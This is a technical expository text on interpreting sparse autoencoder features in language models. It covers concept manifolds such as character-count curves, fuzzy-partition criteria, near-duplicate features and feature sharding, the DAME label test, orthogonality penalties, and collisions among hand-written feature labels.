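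Haiku's average activations for the 150 counts form a twisted curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among them. A linear formula fitted to the activations still predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985. If the model stored the count as a magnitude along a single direction, the 150 positions would either crowd together or need very long vectors at the far end. A curve can keep neighbouring counts similar and other counts well apart without either problem. Researchers call a curve or surface of this kind a manifold, or a concept manifold if positions on it stand for values of a concept.

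The ten decoder directions mark points along the curve. Mixtures of two or three neighbouring directions reproduce all 150 averages closely, with slight kinks near the directions. Erasing the curve's six dimensions had a large effect on Haiku only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the activation with the average for a different count changed where the model predicted line breaks.

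T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the search with public models and SAEs. It found similar hill-shaped curves, including one that peaks near 62 characters in Llama-3.1-8B and one near 69 in Gemma-2-9B. The peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features in each model covered almost the whole range from 0 to 149. The GPT-2 versions predicted at most 20% of the line breaks correctly, and their curves were less clean and concentrated near the ends of the range.

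### Applying the criteria to the family

Gurnee and colleagues already plot relative activation, so the fuzzy criteria translate directly to their curves, although the paper itself does not use them.

Convexity requires that a feature's response curve not dip and rise again as the count grows. The character-count curves appear to pass, since each rises once and falls once. The team also trained 150 probes on the same activations, one to recognise each count, and these fail the test. Each probe responds most strongly at its own count, falls away on both sides and then rebounds. This "ringing" arises when a long curve has to fit into a few dimensions. The features' decoder directions show it too, but an encoder that sets weak responses to zero probably removes the rebound from their activations. Sampling noise will cause small dips in any measured curve, so a sensible score is the depth of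 the deepest dip as a share of the peak.

Coverage, distinguishability and complementarity all depend on how neighbouring curves cross. Gurnee and colleagues don't report the heights at which curves cross or the sums of their degrees, so the numbers here are illustrative. Two features might have triangular curves with equal maximum activations, one active from 35 to 55 characters and peaking at 45, the other active from 45 to 65 and peaking at 55. These curves cross at 50 characters with a degree of 0.5, and between the peaks the two degrees always add up to one, as in a strong fuzzy partition.

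However, the decoder multiplies each activation by a vector. If the degrees add up to one, the reconstruction moves in a straight line from the tip of one vector to the tip of the other, cutting the corner that the model's own curve goes around. Suppose that the curve between the tips is an arc of a circle centred on the origin. Let φ be the angle between the two decoder directions and t the angle already travelled from the first. To stay on the arc, the relative activations must be

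μ₁ = sin(φ − t) / sin φ  and  μ₂ = sin t / sin φ

Halfway along, their sum is 1/cos(φ/2), which is always greater than one.

| Curves | Height of crossing | Similarity of neighbours | Sum of degrees halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Arc, directions 60° apart | 0.58 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Arc, directions 90° apart | 0.71 | 0.17 | 1.41 |

Gurnee and colleagues describe the joint profiles of neighbouring features as sinusoidal, so the arcs are more realistic than the triangles. For a family like this, complementarity mainly measures how sharply the curve bends between neighbouring features. A sum of 1.15 does not mean there is an extra feature, and forcing the sum down to one would make the halfway reconstruction 13% too short. A sum well above 1.41 would be a better sign of an extra feature, because neighbouring directions in this family are less than 90° apart, so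 two features alone should not reach 1.41.

Averaging can distort all of these scores. A feature reaches its maximum on a single token, but its average at its best count will be lower because the model's estimate of the count is noisy. If the averages peak at 0.8, the crossing at 0.58 becomes 0.46, which is below the usual coverage threshold, and the sum of 1.15 becomes 0.92. Dividing each average curve by its own peak before scoring removes this effect.

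Choosing the right variable also matters. In one dictionary, three features respond over the same stretch of about 20 to 45 characters. One fires at all line widths, another mostly on wide lines, and the third mostly when the line is nearly full. Plotted against the character count alone, they look like near-duplicates. A second family in Haiku responds to the length of individual tokens, with overlapping features for short, medium and long words. Some common tokens activate none of them, so the family's coverage is zero. The team suspects that features specific to each token partly carry the length of those tokens, so the model may still represent it.

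A dictionary can also score well when it has too many features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. The SAEs with more features divided the circle into narrower arcs, because this slightly reduced the training loss. If all the arcs shrink together, the similarity between neighbours barely changes, since it is a ratio of areas, and complementarity improves. For evenly spaced directions, the formula above gives a halfway sum of 1.08 with 8 features and 1.01 with 24. Yet with 24 features, neighbouring decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and a reader would struggle to give them different names. The fuzzy criterion that would catch this is the limit on the number of terms.

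Michaud and colleagues worried that large dictionaries might waste most of their features in this way. In one of their simulations, a single manifold took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million covered only 3 million distinct things. They left open whether real SAEs do this. When their toy manifolds also varied in magnitude, the SAEs did not keep dividing them. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues found very similar response curves in dictionaries of different sizes, so the division into ten does not seem to depend on dictionary size. Ten is one more than the limit of nine that Alonso, Castiello and Mencar set for fuzzy partitions.

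### Three ways to represent a curved structure

The character-count family could be unusually tidy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of quantities. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that stated ages, temperatures, dates, colours and other values, and found that the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation gradually along one of these also changed the model's output gradually. As they moved it along the temperature curve, for example, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "warm" and "hot" shifted accordingly.

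The paper distinguishes three ways in which an SAE can represent such a structure. In capture, the same small group of features fires at every point, and their decoder directions together span the space that contains the structure. These features act as shared coordinates, and how strongly each one fires determines the position. In shattering, each feature fires on its own patch of the structure with little overlap, so the active feature changes from one patch to the next. In dilution, several features fire at each point and the active set changes gradually, so covering the structure takes many more features than it has dimensions. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which features respond to limited regions.

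To test this on data with known structure, Bhalla and colleagues built an artificial dataset from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, spirals and line segments. Each input was the sum of points from four shapes in a 128-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. For each shape, they kept only about as many features as the dimensions it occupies and measured how much of its variance those features could reconstruct. Capture was best with about four active features. The SAEs shattered the shapes with fewer active features and diluted them with many more. The regime therefore depends partly on the sparsity setting, as do any fuzzy scores computed on the resulting family.

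The paper trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution. Reconstruction of each structure kept improving as features were added, well past the number of dimensions it occupied. Many individual features still had smooth, local response curves. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives an example that resembles a fuzzy partition of temperature. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature curve, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other. In a diluted family, however, several features cover the same stretch. Their similarity and summed relative activations will be high, which correctly indicates that a reader should not expect one feature per range.

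A readable feature can fail a convexity test, as the features for years show. In most of the SAEs, some features represented the decade and others responded to the last digit, firing every ten years. A feature for years ending in 7 has separate peaks when plotted against the year, so it fails the test badly, but it has a single peak and an obvious name when plotted against the last digit. Researchers should therefore look for another variable before calling a feature that fails the test unreadable.

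The definition needs a small change for circular quantities such as the days of the week, because every point on a circle lies between any two others in one direction or the other. A workable version, again a translation, requires that for every threshold, the values with at least that degree of membership form a single unbroken arc.

For example, curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1 are neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared them with SAE features for curve orientation. The neurons cover the 360° of orientation coarsely and leave gaps, while the SAE features fill most of those gaps and so would score better on coverage. Some of the neurons respond again when a curve is rotated by half a turn, so they fail the arc test over 360° but pass it if opposite orientations count as the same.

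### Why shared coordinates fail the criteria

An artificial example shows how the criteria apply to a code based on coordinates. Suppose that a network represents compass bearings as points on a circle, and that an SAE has just two features for them, with activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, where θ is the angle anticlockwise from due east. After the decoder subtracts a fixed offset, the two activations give the exact position of every point on the circle. The first feature measures how far east a bearing points, and the second measures how far north.

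The two features do badly as fuzzy sets. Their relative activations are both 0.85 at north-east, so they overlap heavily by the possibility measure. Both are 0.15 at south-west, so coverage there is far below 0.5. The sum of the degrees ranges from 0.29 to 1.71. The first feature has a degree of 0.5 at both due north and due south, and only the second distinguishes them. Yet anyone who can read a map can interpret the two features if they consider them together.

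Narrowing the features to reduce their overlap would destroy the code, because the position depends on both features' values together. The criteria assume that each set is a category and that its membership degree shows how well an item fits it. But for a coordinate, an intermediate value indicates a definite location, and a low value is as informative as a high one.

A second problem is that the choice of coordinates can be arbitrary. Fel and colleagues developed the block-sparse featurizer, an alternative to SAEs that switches whole groups of directions on or off together. One block represented the full circle of curve orientations that the SAE features had divided into slices. Within a block, the method reconstructs equally well if all the directions rotate together, so no individual direction has a special meaning. A fuzzy score for a single direction could therefore change with the rotation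 even though the representation stayed the same. The block's activations can also be negative, unlike membership degrees. Fel and colleagues instead use the overall size of a block's activation to measure how strongly the concept is present, and the position inside the block to identify which version of it is present.

On artificial data similar to that of Bhalla and colleagues, these featurizers recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance using one block per shape. The best-matching features of a standard TopK SAE recovered about 53%. This is evidence for treating some groups of features as units, although the data consisted of the kind of structures the blocks assume.

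### Finding a family before scoring it

Labels are an unreliable way to find these families. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks, but the differences between them weren't obvious from the text on which they fired and became clear only when the team tested them on synthetic text. T-Tech found that automatic descriptions of position features often sounded plausible but missed the features' role. A family can therefore pass the shape criteria while its labels fail cointension.

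If the quantity is known in advance, researchers can find these features with the method behind the character-count result. They prepare text in which the quantity takes many values, average each feature's activation at each value, and keep the features whose averages vary most. T-Tech used this variance because it detects hill-shaped curves that a test for a simple trend misses.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to search for feature families when the quantity they divide is unknown. The method links every pair of features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold, and treats each connected group as a candidate family. It then reconstructs activations using only that group and looks for structure in the result. This and a related clustering method found circles for the days of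 the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that direction is the wrong way to identify features that share a quantity, because features that act as coordinates can be nearly perpendicular and features on separate patches of a curve need not point the same way. They compared five measures of relatedness on the top three features each for colours, days and temperature. Two measures based on which features fire together gave the clearest groups, while cosine similarity did not separate the three families. The test covered only nine features, however, and the circles discussed earlier show that cosine similarity sometimes works.

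One of the two successful measures also helps to tell the regimes apart. It records only whether each feature is on or off, and fits an Ising model, a statistical model borrowed from physics. The model gives each pair of features a coupling, which is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each fires and for the influence of the other features. For a group G, the paper defines

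ρ(G) = (positive couplings − negative couplings) / (number of pairs)

A small group with ρ near +1 is in the capture regime, and a large group with ρ near −1 is in the shattering regime. A large group with an intermediate ρ is diluted.

An idealised family like the character-count features would fall on the shattering side. Ten features make 45 pairs, of which nine are neighbours. If neighbours have positive couplings and all other pairs have negative ones, ρ is (9 − 36)/45 = −0.6. If features two places apart also have positive couplings, ρ rises to −0.24, and the family starts to look diluted.

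The fuzzy scores make sense for a group with a clearly negative ρ, once someone has identified the quantity and ordered the features along it. A small group with ρ near +1 needs a different test, such as how much of the structure its features can reconstruct together. Bhalla and colleagues used co-firing to recover the known families for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But they call the method a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make the groups less distinct.

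Scores for whole families may at least be more stable than scores for single features. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different types, the individual features matched poorly, but the SAEs' activations on inputs from one known manifold lined up closely.

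## Distinguishability: near-duplicate features in 600 dictionaries

Most features in a dictionary do not belong to an ordered family like the character counts, so a researcher has to check whether arbitrary pairs are distinguishable. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports this check for more than 600 SAEs of seven types, trained on language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters.

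### Five requirements and their fuzzy counterparts

Zhang and Wang object that researchers judge SAEs by many separate measures, such as reconstruction error, L0 and the share of dead features, without saying what goal these measures should serve together. They propose using features as the basic units of an explanation, because words in the prompt are too ambiguous. If an explanation of a model's output points to the word "Socrates", the model could be responding to the name, its place in a logical argument or the capital letter. Features are better units only if they match concepts one to one.

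Four of the five requirements rule out the ways this matching can fail. Two features for one concept violate non-redundancy, a concept without a feature violates completeness, a feature for two unrelated concepts violates monosemanticity, and a feature for no concept is a dead unit. If the dictionary is the wrong size, at least one of these failures must occur. With four features for five concepts, either one concept has no feature or one feature covers two concepts. With six features, either one is dead or two share a concept.

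The fifth requirement, that few features be active on each input, does not follow from the matching. Zhang and Wang add it because nobody can understand an explanation with a thousand terms, even if every term is clear.

| Requirement | Main measurement | Nearest fuzzy criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Cosine similarity of decoder directions | Distinguishability |
| Completeness | Reconstruction error | Coverage in intent, error-free reconstruction in practice |
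| Monosemanticity | DAME, a ranking test for labels | Cointension, with a language model as the reader |
| No dead units | How often each feature fires | Normality |
| Few active features | L0 | Limited overlap |

The translations in the last column are not from the paper. Zhang and Wang cite no work on fuzzy sets, and "fuzz" in their text refers only to the unrelated scoring method of Paulo and colleagues, so they seem to have arrived at a similar list independently. Complementarity is the main fuzzy criterion with no counterpart, since a one-to-one matching does not specify how the strengths of different features should add up.

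The derivation assumes a fixed set of concepts, and which features are redundant depends on how detailed those concepts are. Features for "the" and "whose" are duplicates if "determiner" is one concept, but both are needed if articles and possessives are separate concepts. Nobody has a full list of a language model's concepts, so Zhang and Wang treat all their measurements as proxies.

### Comparing decoder directions

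Distinguishability in a fuzzy partition depends on which items belong to each set. Zhang and Wang instead compare the directions that two features write:

cos(i, j) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The result is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A pair counts as redundant at 0.7 or above, an angle of at most about 46°. Zhang and Wang took this threshold from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. The threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

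The "if" part of a fuzzy rule determines when the rule applies, as the encoder does for a feature, and the "then" part determines what follows, as the decoder does. "If the room is cold, open the valve" and "if the tank is full, open the valve" have the same conclusion but clearly different conditions. Comparing only the conclusions would make these rules look like duplicates.

Zhang and Wang give two reasons for preferring the decoder. First, activations in these models cluster around a common average direction. A feature whose encoder weights pointed close to that average would fire on nearly every token, so sparsity keeps the encoder weights almost perpendicular to it. The encoder's direction therefore partly reflects sparsity, which makes it a poor guide to the feature's concept.

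Second, training discourages two features from having the same encoder. Such features fire together at the same strength, so one feature that writes the sum of their decoder directions could replace them with a lower sparsity penalty. Standard training has no comparable pressure against two features writing the same direction on different inputs.

The second argument doesn't apply to exact duplicates under the original sparsity penalty. Suppose two identical features each fire at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single replacement must have a decoder direction of length one, so it has to fire at strength 2 to produce the same vector, and the penalty is still 2. Merging helps only if the SAE limits the number of active features, as TopK does.

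Two features with similar decoders but different encoders may also show an SAE separating two related concepts. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of SAEs for text embeddings, found an average cosine similarity of only 0.57 between a feature's own encoder and decoder directions. The similarity was lower for features with a close neighbour in decoder space. The paper attributes this to the encoder needing a more specialised way to detect such a feature without interference from the neighbour.

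To check whether decoder similarity reflects meaning, Zhang and Wang used a language model to label features from their strongest examples, then measured how similar the labels were. Across 95,206 pairs from 136 SAEs, label similarity rose with decoder similarity (rank correlation 0.42), and the correlation was positive in 130 of the SAEs. This supports using decoder similarity as a rough screen for pairs worth examining, but a correlation of 0.42 leaves many pairs whose directions and labels disagree. Some of the correlation may arise because features with similar decoders often fire on the same tokens, so the labelling model is given similar text for both.

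### Similar directions without duplication

Two features can have a cosine of 0.7 even when no reader would call them duplicates. For example, a dictionary might have eight features for compass bearings, with decoder directions evenly spaced around a circle. Neighbouring directions would be 45° apart and have a cosine of 0.71. A cutoff of 0.7 would count all eight neighbouring pairs as redundant, although "north" and "north-east" are different bearings.

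Combinations of concepts create the same problem. If the directions for "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular, a third feature that fires on red triangles and writes an equal mixture of the two again has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Researchers call this merging of independent concepts into one feature "feature composition". *Tree SAE* (2026) measures it by averaging each feature's highest cosine with any other feature. High decoder similarity can therefore count as evidence of duplication in one paper and of composition in another, and the two can be distinguished only by checking which inputs the features fire on.

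### Dominant features have more near-duplicates

The share of pairs above the threshold is a poor summary of redundancy in a large dictionary. If each of 16,384 features had exactly one near-duplicate, half the dictionary would be superfluous, but only 0.006% of the pairs would be above the threshold. Counting the near-duplicates of each feature avoids this problem.

Zhang and Wang also argue that some features matter more than others. They define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

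ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

Averaging this over many tokens gives the feature's mean dominance. Unlike relative activation, dominance compares a feature with everything else active on the same token. The distribution is very uneven. In the median SAE, the ten features that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs for more than 30%.

Zhang and Wang ranked the features of each SAE by mean dominance, split them into quarters and counted redundant links, which are pairs of features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a feature in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many links as the average active feature (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74). Features in that quarter had more links than average in 71.5% of the SAEs.

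They left out dead features, meaning those that never fired on their sample. The decoder directions of dead features often stay close to their random starting values and can match by accident. In JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, more than half of the apparent duplicates involved a dead feature. In fuzzy terms, two dead features are a pair of empty sets, so there is no point in asking whether a reader can tell them apart.

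Near-duplicates are uncommon: the average share of features with one did not exceed 4% in any quarter for any type of SAE. But they are concentrated among the most dominant features. In SAEs trained with the original penalty, 26% of the ten most dominant features had a near-duplicate within the top quarter. Near-duplicates were also more common in the smallest models. In one group of SAEs for a one-layer model trained on simple stories, 28.6% of the features in the top quarter had a near-duplicate there. A person who starts with the strongest features on a token is therefore more likely to find a duplicate than one who inspects features at random.

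### DAME: ranking passages from a label

Zhang and Wang's test of monosemanticity is called Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). It works as follows:

1. Sort the features that fire often enough by mean dominance, split them into quarters and draw 20 features from each.
2. For each feature, show a language model the 20 passages with the strongest activations. The model sees which token activated the feature most but no activation values, and it writes a one-sentence label under an instruction to use at most 15 words.
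3. Put the next 20 strongest passages in a high group, the 20 after those in a middle group and the 20 weakest in a low group. The low group may include passages on which the feature doesn't fire.
4. Give a judge model the label and one passage from each group, and ask it to rank the three by how strongly the feature activates. Repeat this 20 times.
5. Score the feature by the share of questions in which the judge gets the whole order right.

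There are six possible orders, so random guessing would score about 17%.

Unlike detection and fuzzing, DAME tests whether a label predicts how strongly a feature activates across passages that all activate it, which is part of what a fuzzy reading requires. Because DAME uses ranks, it also doesn't depend on the feature's maximum.

Zhang and Wang checked this on 80 artificial features with known rules. For each feature, they wrote a correct label and a wrong one that swapped the cases of high and medium activation. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. A method that predicts activation in fixed bands did so for 67, and methods based on whether the feature fires did so for at most 22. However, DAME tests only the order of activations, so a feature could pass even if half its maximum activation did not correspond to half membership in any sense a reader would recognise.

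On the SAEs for real language models, the judge ranked 61.8% of the questions correctly for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is statistically clear but small, and 65.2% of the SAEs showed it. It varied by type. It was largest, at 5.9 percentage points, in BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, and it was slightly reversed in two other types. Zhang and Wang suspect those two types had too many active features for dominance to mean much.

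Several checks support the result. The gap remained among features that fired about equally often, and when labels could be longer. Two others make its size and generality less certain. On six SAEs, the average gap ranged from 3 to 19 points depending on which models wrote and judged the labels. In SAEs for the larger Qwen3 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only 42% to 50% showed any deficit, no more than expected if dominance made no difference. The result therefore holds for many SAEs on small models, but it is not yet a general rule.

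DAME also does not count the concepts a feature responds to, so a feature that fires on two unrelated things can score well if one short sentence names both. Zhang and Wang accept this and describe the score as evidence relevant to monosemanticity, since it directly measures how well a label predicts activation.

### Two determiner features

Two measures of distinguishability can disagree widely, as they do for one pair of features in a 65,536-feature SAE for the model Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and the other fires on possessive forms such as "whose" and "'s".

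| Compared property | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Decoder directions (cosine) | 0.74 |
| Encoder directions (cosine) | 0.21 |
| Tokens on which the features fire (overlap) | 0.019 |
| Effects on the score of one output token (cosine) | 0.94 |

On a sample of held-out text, the article feature fired 316 times and the possessive feature 57 times, with seven tokens in common. The overlap is the number of shared tokens divided by the number on which either feature fires:

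7 / (316 + 57 − 7) = 0.019

This is the fuzzy similarity S with every positive membership degree counted as 1. By this measure the two sets are almost completely distinct. Possibility could still be high, because one token that strongly activates both features is enough to raise it.

To compare the features' effects, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 short prompts such as "His ultimate" and "The proposal's central", and kept the 18 in which neither feature was active on the last token. At that token, they added each feature's decoder direction separately to the model's activations, at the same strength, and measured how much the model's score for "aim" as the next word changed. The article feature's direction raised the score by 0.56 on average, and the possessive feature's by 0.61. The two lists of changes across the 18 prompts had a cosine of 0.94. On average, the pair raised the score by 0.47 more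 than two control features whose decoders pointed in other directions.

The two features therefore differ in membership but have nearly the same effect, at least on this word. The evidence for a shared effect is narrow, since Zhang and Wang chose "aim" after an exploratory search and did not compare the full range of possible next words. Two lists of mostly positive numbers also tend to have a high cosine. Both "the" and "whose" lead a reader to expect a noun, so features for them should share some effects even if they represent separate concepts. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their result is compatible with this explanation.

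In principle the disagreement can be total. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the activation similarity of two features as

E[fᵢfⱼ] / √(E[fᵢ²] E[fⱼ²])

where E is the average over inputs. This takes the strength of firing into account, so it is closer to fuzzy similarity than a count of shared tokens. They prove that decoder similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, or the reverse, even when the SAE reconstructs every input perfectly. For example, two features might write the same direction on separate halves of the data. Two others might always fire together at equal strength and write perpendicular directions. No threshold on one measure can therefore guarantee anything about the other.

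Suvorikova and colleagues also define a causal similarity. They remove each feature's contribution where it naturally fires and compare the resulting changes in the model's output. If the rest of the network acts linearly, causal similarity equals activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the features' decoder directions after the rest of the network has transformed them. Two features that never fire together then have a causal similarity of zero. The determiner pair would probably score close to zero too, despite the 0.94 in Zhang and Wang's experiment. They compared the effects the two features would have in the same place, rather than the effects each has on the tokens where it fires.

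The better measure depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone reading the list of active features on a token needs separate names for articles and possessives, so firing overlap is better because it distinguishes them. Decoder similarity is more useful for investigating why the model expects a noun, since that explanation needs to include both features and the measure helps to find the second one.

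### Feature sharding

Zhang and Wang call this pattern, in which two features write nearly the same direction but have different encoders and fire in separate contexts, feature sharding. In their hypothetical example, a dictionary has no single feature for colour. One feature fires for colour near gendered language, another for colour in a certain grammatical role, and so on. Only one fires at a time, so reconstruction and L0 look good. An explanation that names the active feature would mention the incidental context, so a reader might miss that colour was what mattered.

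Sharding differs from feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on special cases and a narrower feature fires instead. Zhang and Wang examined how often features with similar decoder directions fire on different tokens. They compared these pairs with pairs that had dissimilar decoders but fired about as often.

| Firing pattern | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | Decoder cosine below 0.3 |
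|---|---|---|
| Largely separate tokens | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| One feature's tokens mostly inside the other's | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Nearly the same tokens | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Only the pairs in the third row are clear duplicates in the fuzzy sense. Those in the second row resemble "almost exactly 20 degrees" inside "mild". Unrelated features also usually fire on separate tokens, so separate firing is evidence of sharding only when the decoders are similar.

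When Zhang and Wang also required clearly different encoders, 2.6% to 3.8% of redundant pairs qualified, depending on L0. At least one such pair appeared in 56% of the SAEs with an L0 below 50. Sharding therefore appears in many dictionaries but accounts for little of their redundancy.

Some shards are easy to name. In another SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "they" and another on "he" and "she". The two features have a decoder cosine of 0.76 and shared no tokens in a fresh sample. Zhang and Wang had a language model examine the strongest contexts of all candidate pairs, without telling it which pairs were controls. In two separate readings, it identified distinct subclasses of a common category in 15.8% of the candidates and 3.3% of the controls. The contexts were insufficient to judge about half of the candidates, so it is still uncertain what share of shards divide a concept as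 neatly as the pronoun features do.

### Training features to point apart

Ordinary training can favour features that mix a concept with its context. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *C2R* for a simple model with two features. Suppose a token requires a colour direction at strength 4 and a perpendicular context direction at strength 3. Under the original sparsity penalty, two separate features incur a penalty of 4 + 3 = 7. One feature pointing along the combined direction reconstructs the token just as well and incurs a penalty of √(4² + 3²) = 5. Its decoder has a cosine of 0.8 with the pure colour direction, so the combined feature and a pure colour feature would count as redundant.

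A direct response is to penalise similar decoder directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty on high cosine similarity between features, with the aim of reducing absorption and composition. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a similar term to a TopK SAE, based on the squares of the dot products between decoder directions:

λ · Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)², summed over pairs of features

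A larger λ pushes the directions closer to perpendicular. They cannot all be perpendicular when there are more features than dimensions, but they can come close. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the lowest possible root-mean-square cosine is about 0.035, and random directions already average about 0.036. The penalty can therefore barely lower the cosines between unrelated features, and it acts mostly on related ones. This helps if the related features are duplicates, but if the model places "north" and "north-east" 45° apart, the penalty pushes the dictionary away from the model's geometry.

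*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a penalty that pushes the encoder direction of each top-level feature to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others, so that each feature responds less to the others' outputs. The penalty is meant to prevent duplicates, such as several features for "dog". The paper reports that it is also very effective at reducing the number of features that are never used.

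Jin and colleagues object that OrtSAE tries to fix absorption through decoder geometry, when absorption concerns which features fire. Their method uses decoder similarity only to find each feature's nearest neighbour and to weight the penalty. The penalty is the sum of the L2 norms of the two features' activations over a batch of tokens.

Suppose a concept appears at strength 1 on 100 tokens. If one feature is active on all of them, the result is √100 = 10. If two features are active on 50 tokens each, it is √50 + √50, or about 14.1. The original sparsity penalty is 100 in both cases, so it does not favor the single feature. Jin and colleagues report that their method reduces both absorption and feature splitting, in which a broad concept breaks into narrower features, without harming reconstruction.

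It is less clear whether these methods make features easier to read. Fewer splits and absorbed cases improve structure but do not by themselves show that labels are more accurate. The usual auto-interpretability scores may also be too coarse to detect a benefit, since SAEBench found few statistically significant differences between SAE types on this measure, as Zhang and Wang note. Their comparison with DAME did not include SAEs trained with an orthogonality penalty.

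Decoder geometry alone may also be the wrong target. A penalty on similar decoder directions would push apart the features for "they" and for "he" and "she", which readers can already distinguish. It would not penalize two features that always fire on the same tokens but write perpendicular directions, even though a reader who saw only the activating text could not tell them apart.

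## Distinguishability of names: one label on 101 features

Distinguishability compares sets with different names, so it assumes that each set has its own name. That assumption is usually safe in a fuzzy partition, where the designer chooses the names before defining the sets, but someone who labels features after training can give many of them the same description.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this problem descriptive collision and measures it on labels that people wrote by hand.

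### The 722 labelled features

The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind particular behaviours of two language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. These behaviours included making verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the secretaries near the cars have", and guessing a person's profession from a short biography. The team estimated how much each feature affected the output, kept those with the largest effects, and labelled them by what they fire on or what they make the model predict.

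McCann counts 722 labelled features but only 235 distinct labels, and 593 of the features (82.1%) share their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applies to 101 features, followed by "plural animate nouns" with 36 and "promotes singular verbs" with 25. The totals may be slightly off, since the paper's figures for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747 rather than 722, and the paper mentions only one duplicate.

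The average label covers 3.07 features, but this figure understates the problem for someone reading about a particular feature, because more than half of the labels apply to a single feature and pull the average down. The paper's counts imply that a randomly chosen feature shares its label with more than 20 others on average.

McCann counts labels as the same only if they match word for word. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" therefore count as three labels, although most readers would take them to mean the same thing. Together, the three labels cover 41 features.

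### Label information in bits

McCann also measures, in bits, how much a label narrows down which feature it refers to. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of four features takes two bits. If two of the four are labeled "plural nouns" and the other two "verbs", reading the label halves the options, so it provides one bit and leaves one bit of uncertainty.

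Uneven sharing conveys less. If three features are "plural nouns" and one is "verbs", the second label identifies its feature completely, but a reader will meet the first label three times out of four and still have three candidates. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × log₂ 3, or 1.19 bits, so the labels convey only 0.81 of the two bits. In general, for N features,

I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

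where nₐ is the number of features with label a, and the sum runs over all labels.

Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits. The labels convey 6.65 of these, or 70%, and leave 2.85, about the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the missing bits. The share conveyed is 61.8% for Gemma and 80.9% for Pythia. McCann attributes the difference mainly to the larger number of Gemma features labelled in the same conceptual area.

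When features share a label, the annotators seem more likely to have stopped once it was good enough for their purpose than to have run out of short labels. McCann argues that short labels must collide, because there are far fewer short descriptions than features. Nearly three quarters of these labels have three words or fewer, but three words from a vocabulary of only 1,000 allow a billion combinations. Even if most are nonsense, that leaves plenty of room to be more specific.

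In the biography task, for example, Marks and colleagues needed to know which features were about gender rather than profession. They removed 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia classifier's circuit, and its accuracy on the group it had handled worst rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. A label like "she" is enough for that decision even if many features share it, but not for claiming that the model uses a particular feature.

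### Whether detection scores can notice

McCann proves that detection scoring, the standard test of whether a label predicts which texts activate a feature, can fail to detect collisions, where features share a label. The score depends only on the label and on which test texts activate the feature, so two features with the same label and the same activating texts must get the same score. A high score therefore cannot show that the label distinguishes them.

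The proof is correct, but it relies on the strong assumption that two features fire identically. Such features are duplicates when treated as yes/no sets, so no description of when they fire could distinguish them. In that case, the problem is in the dictionary rather than the label.

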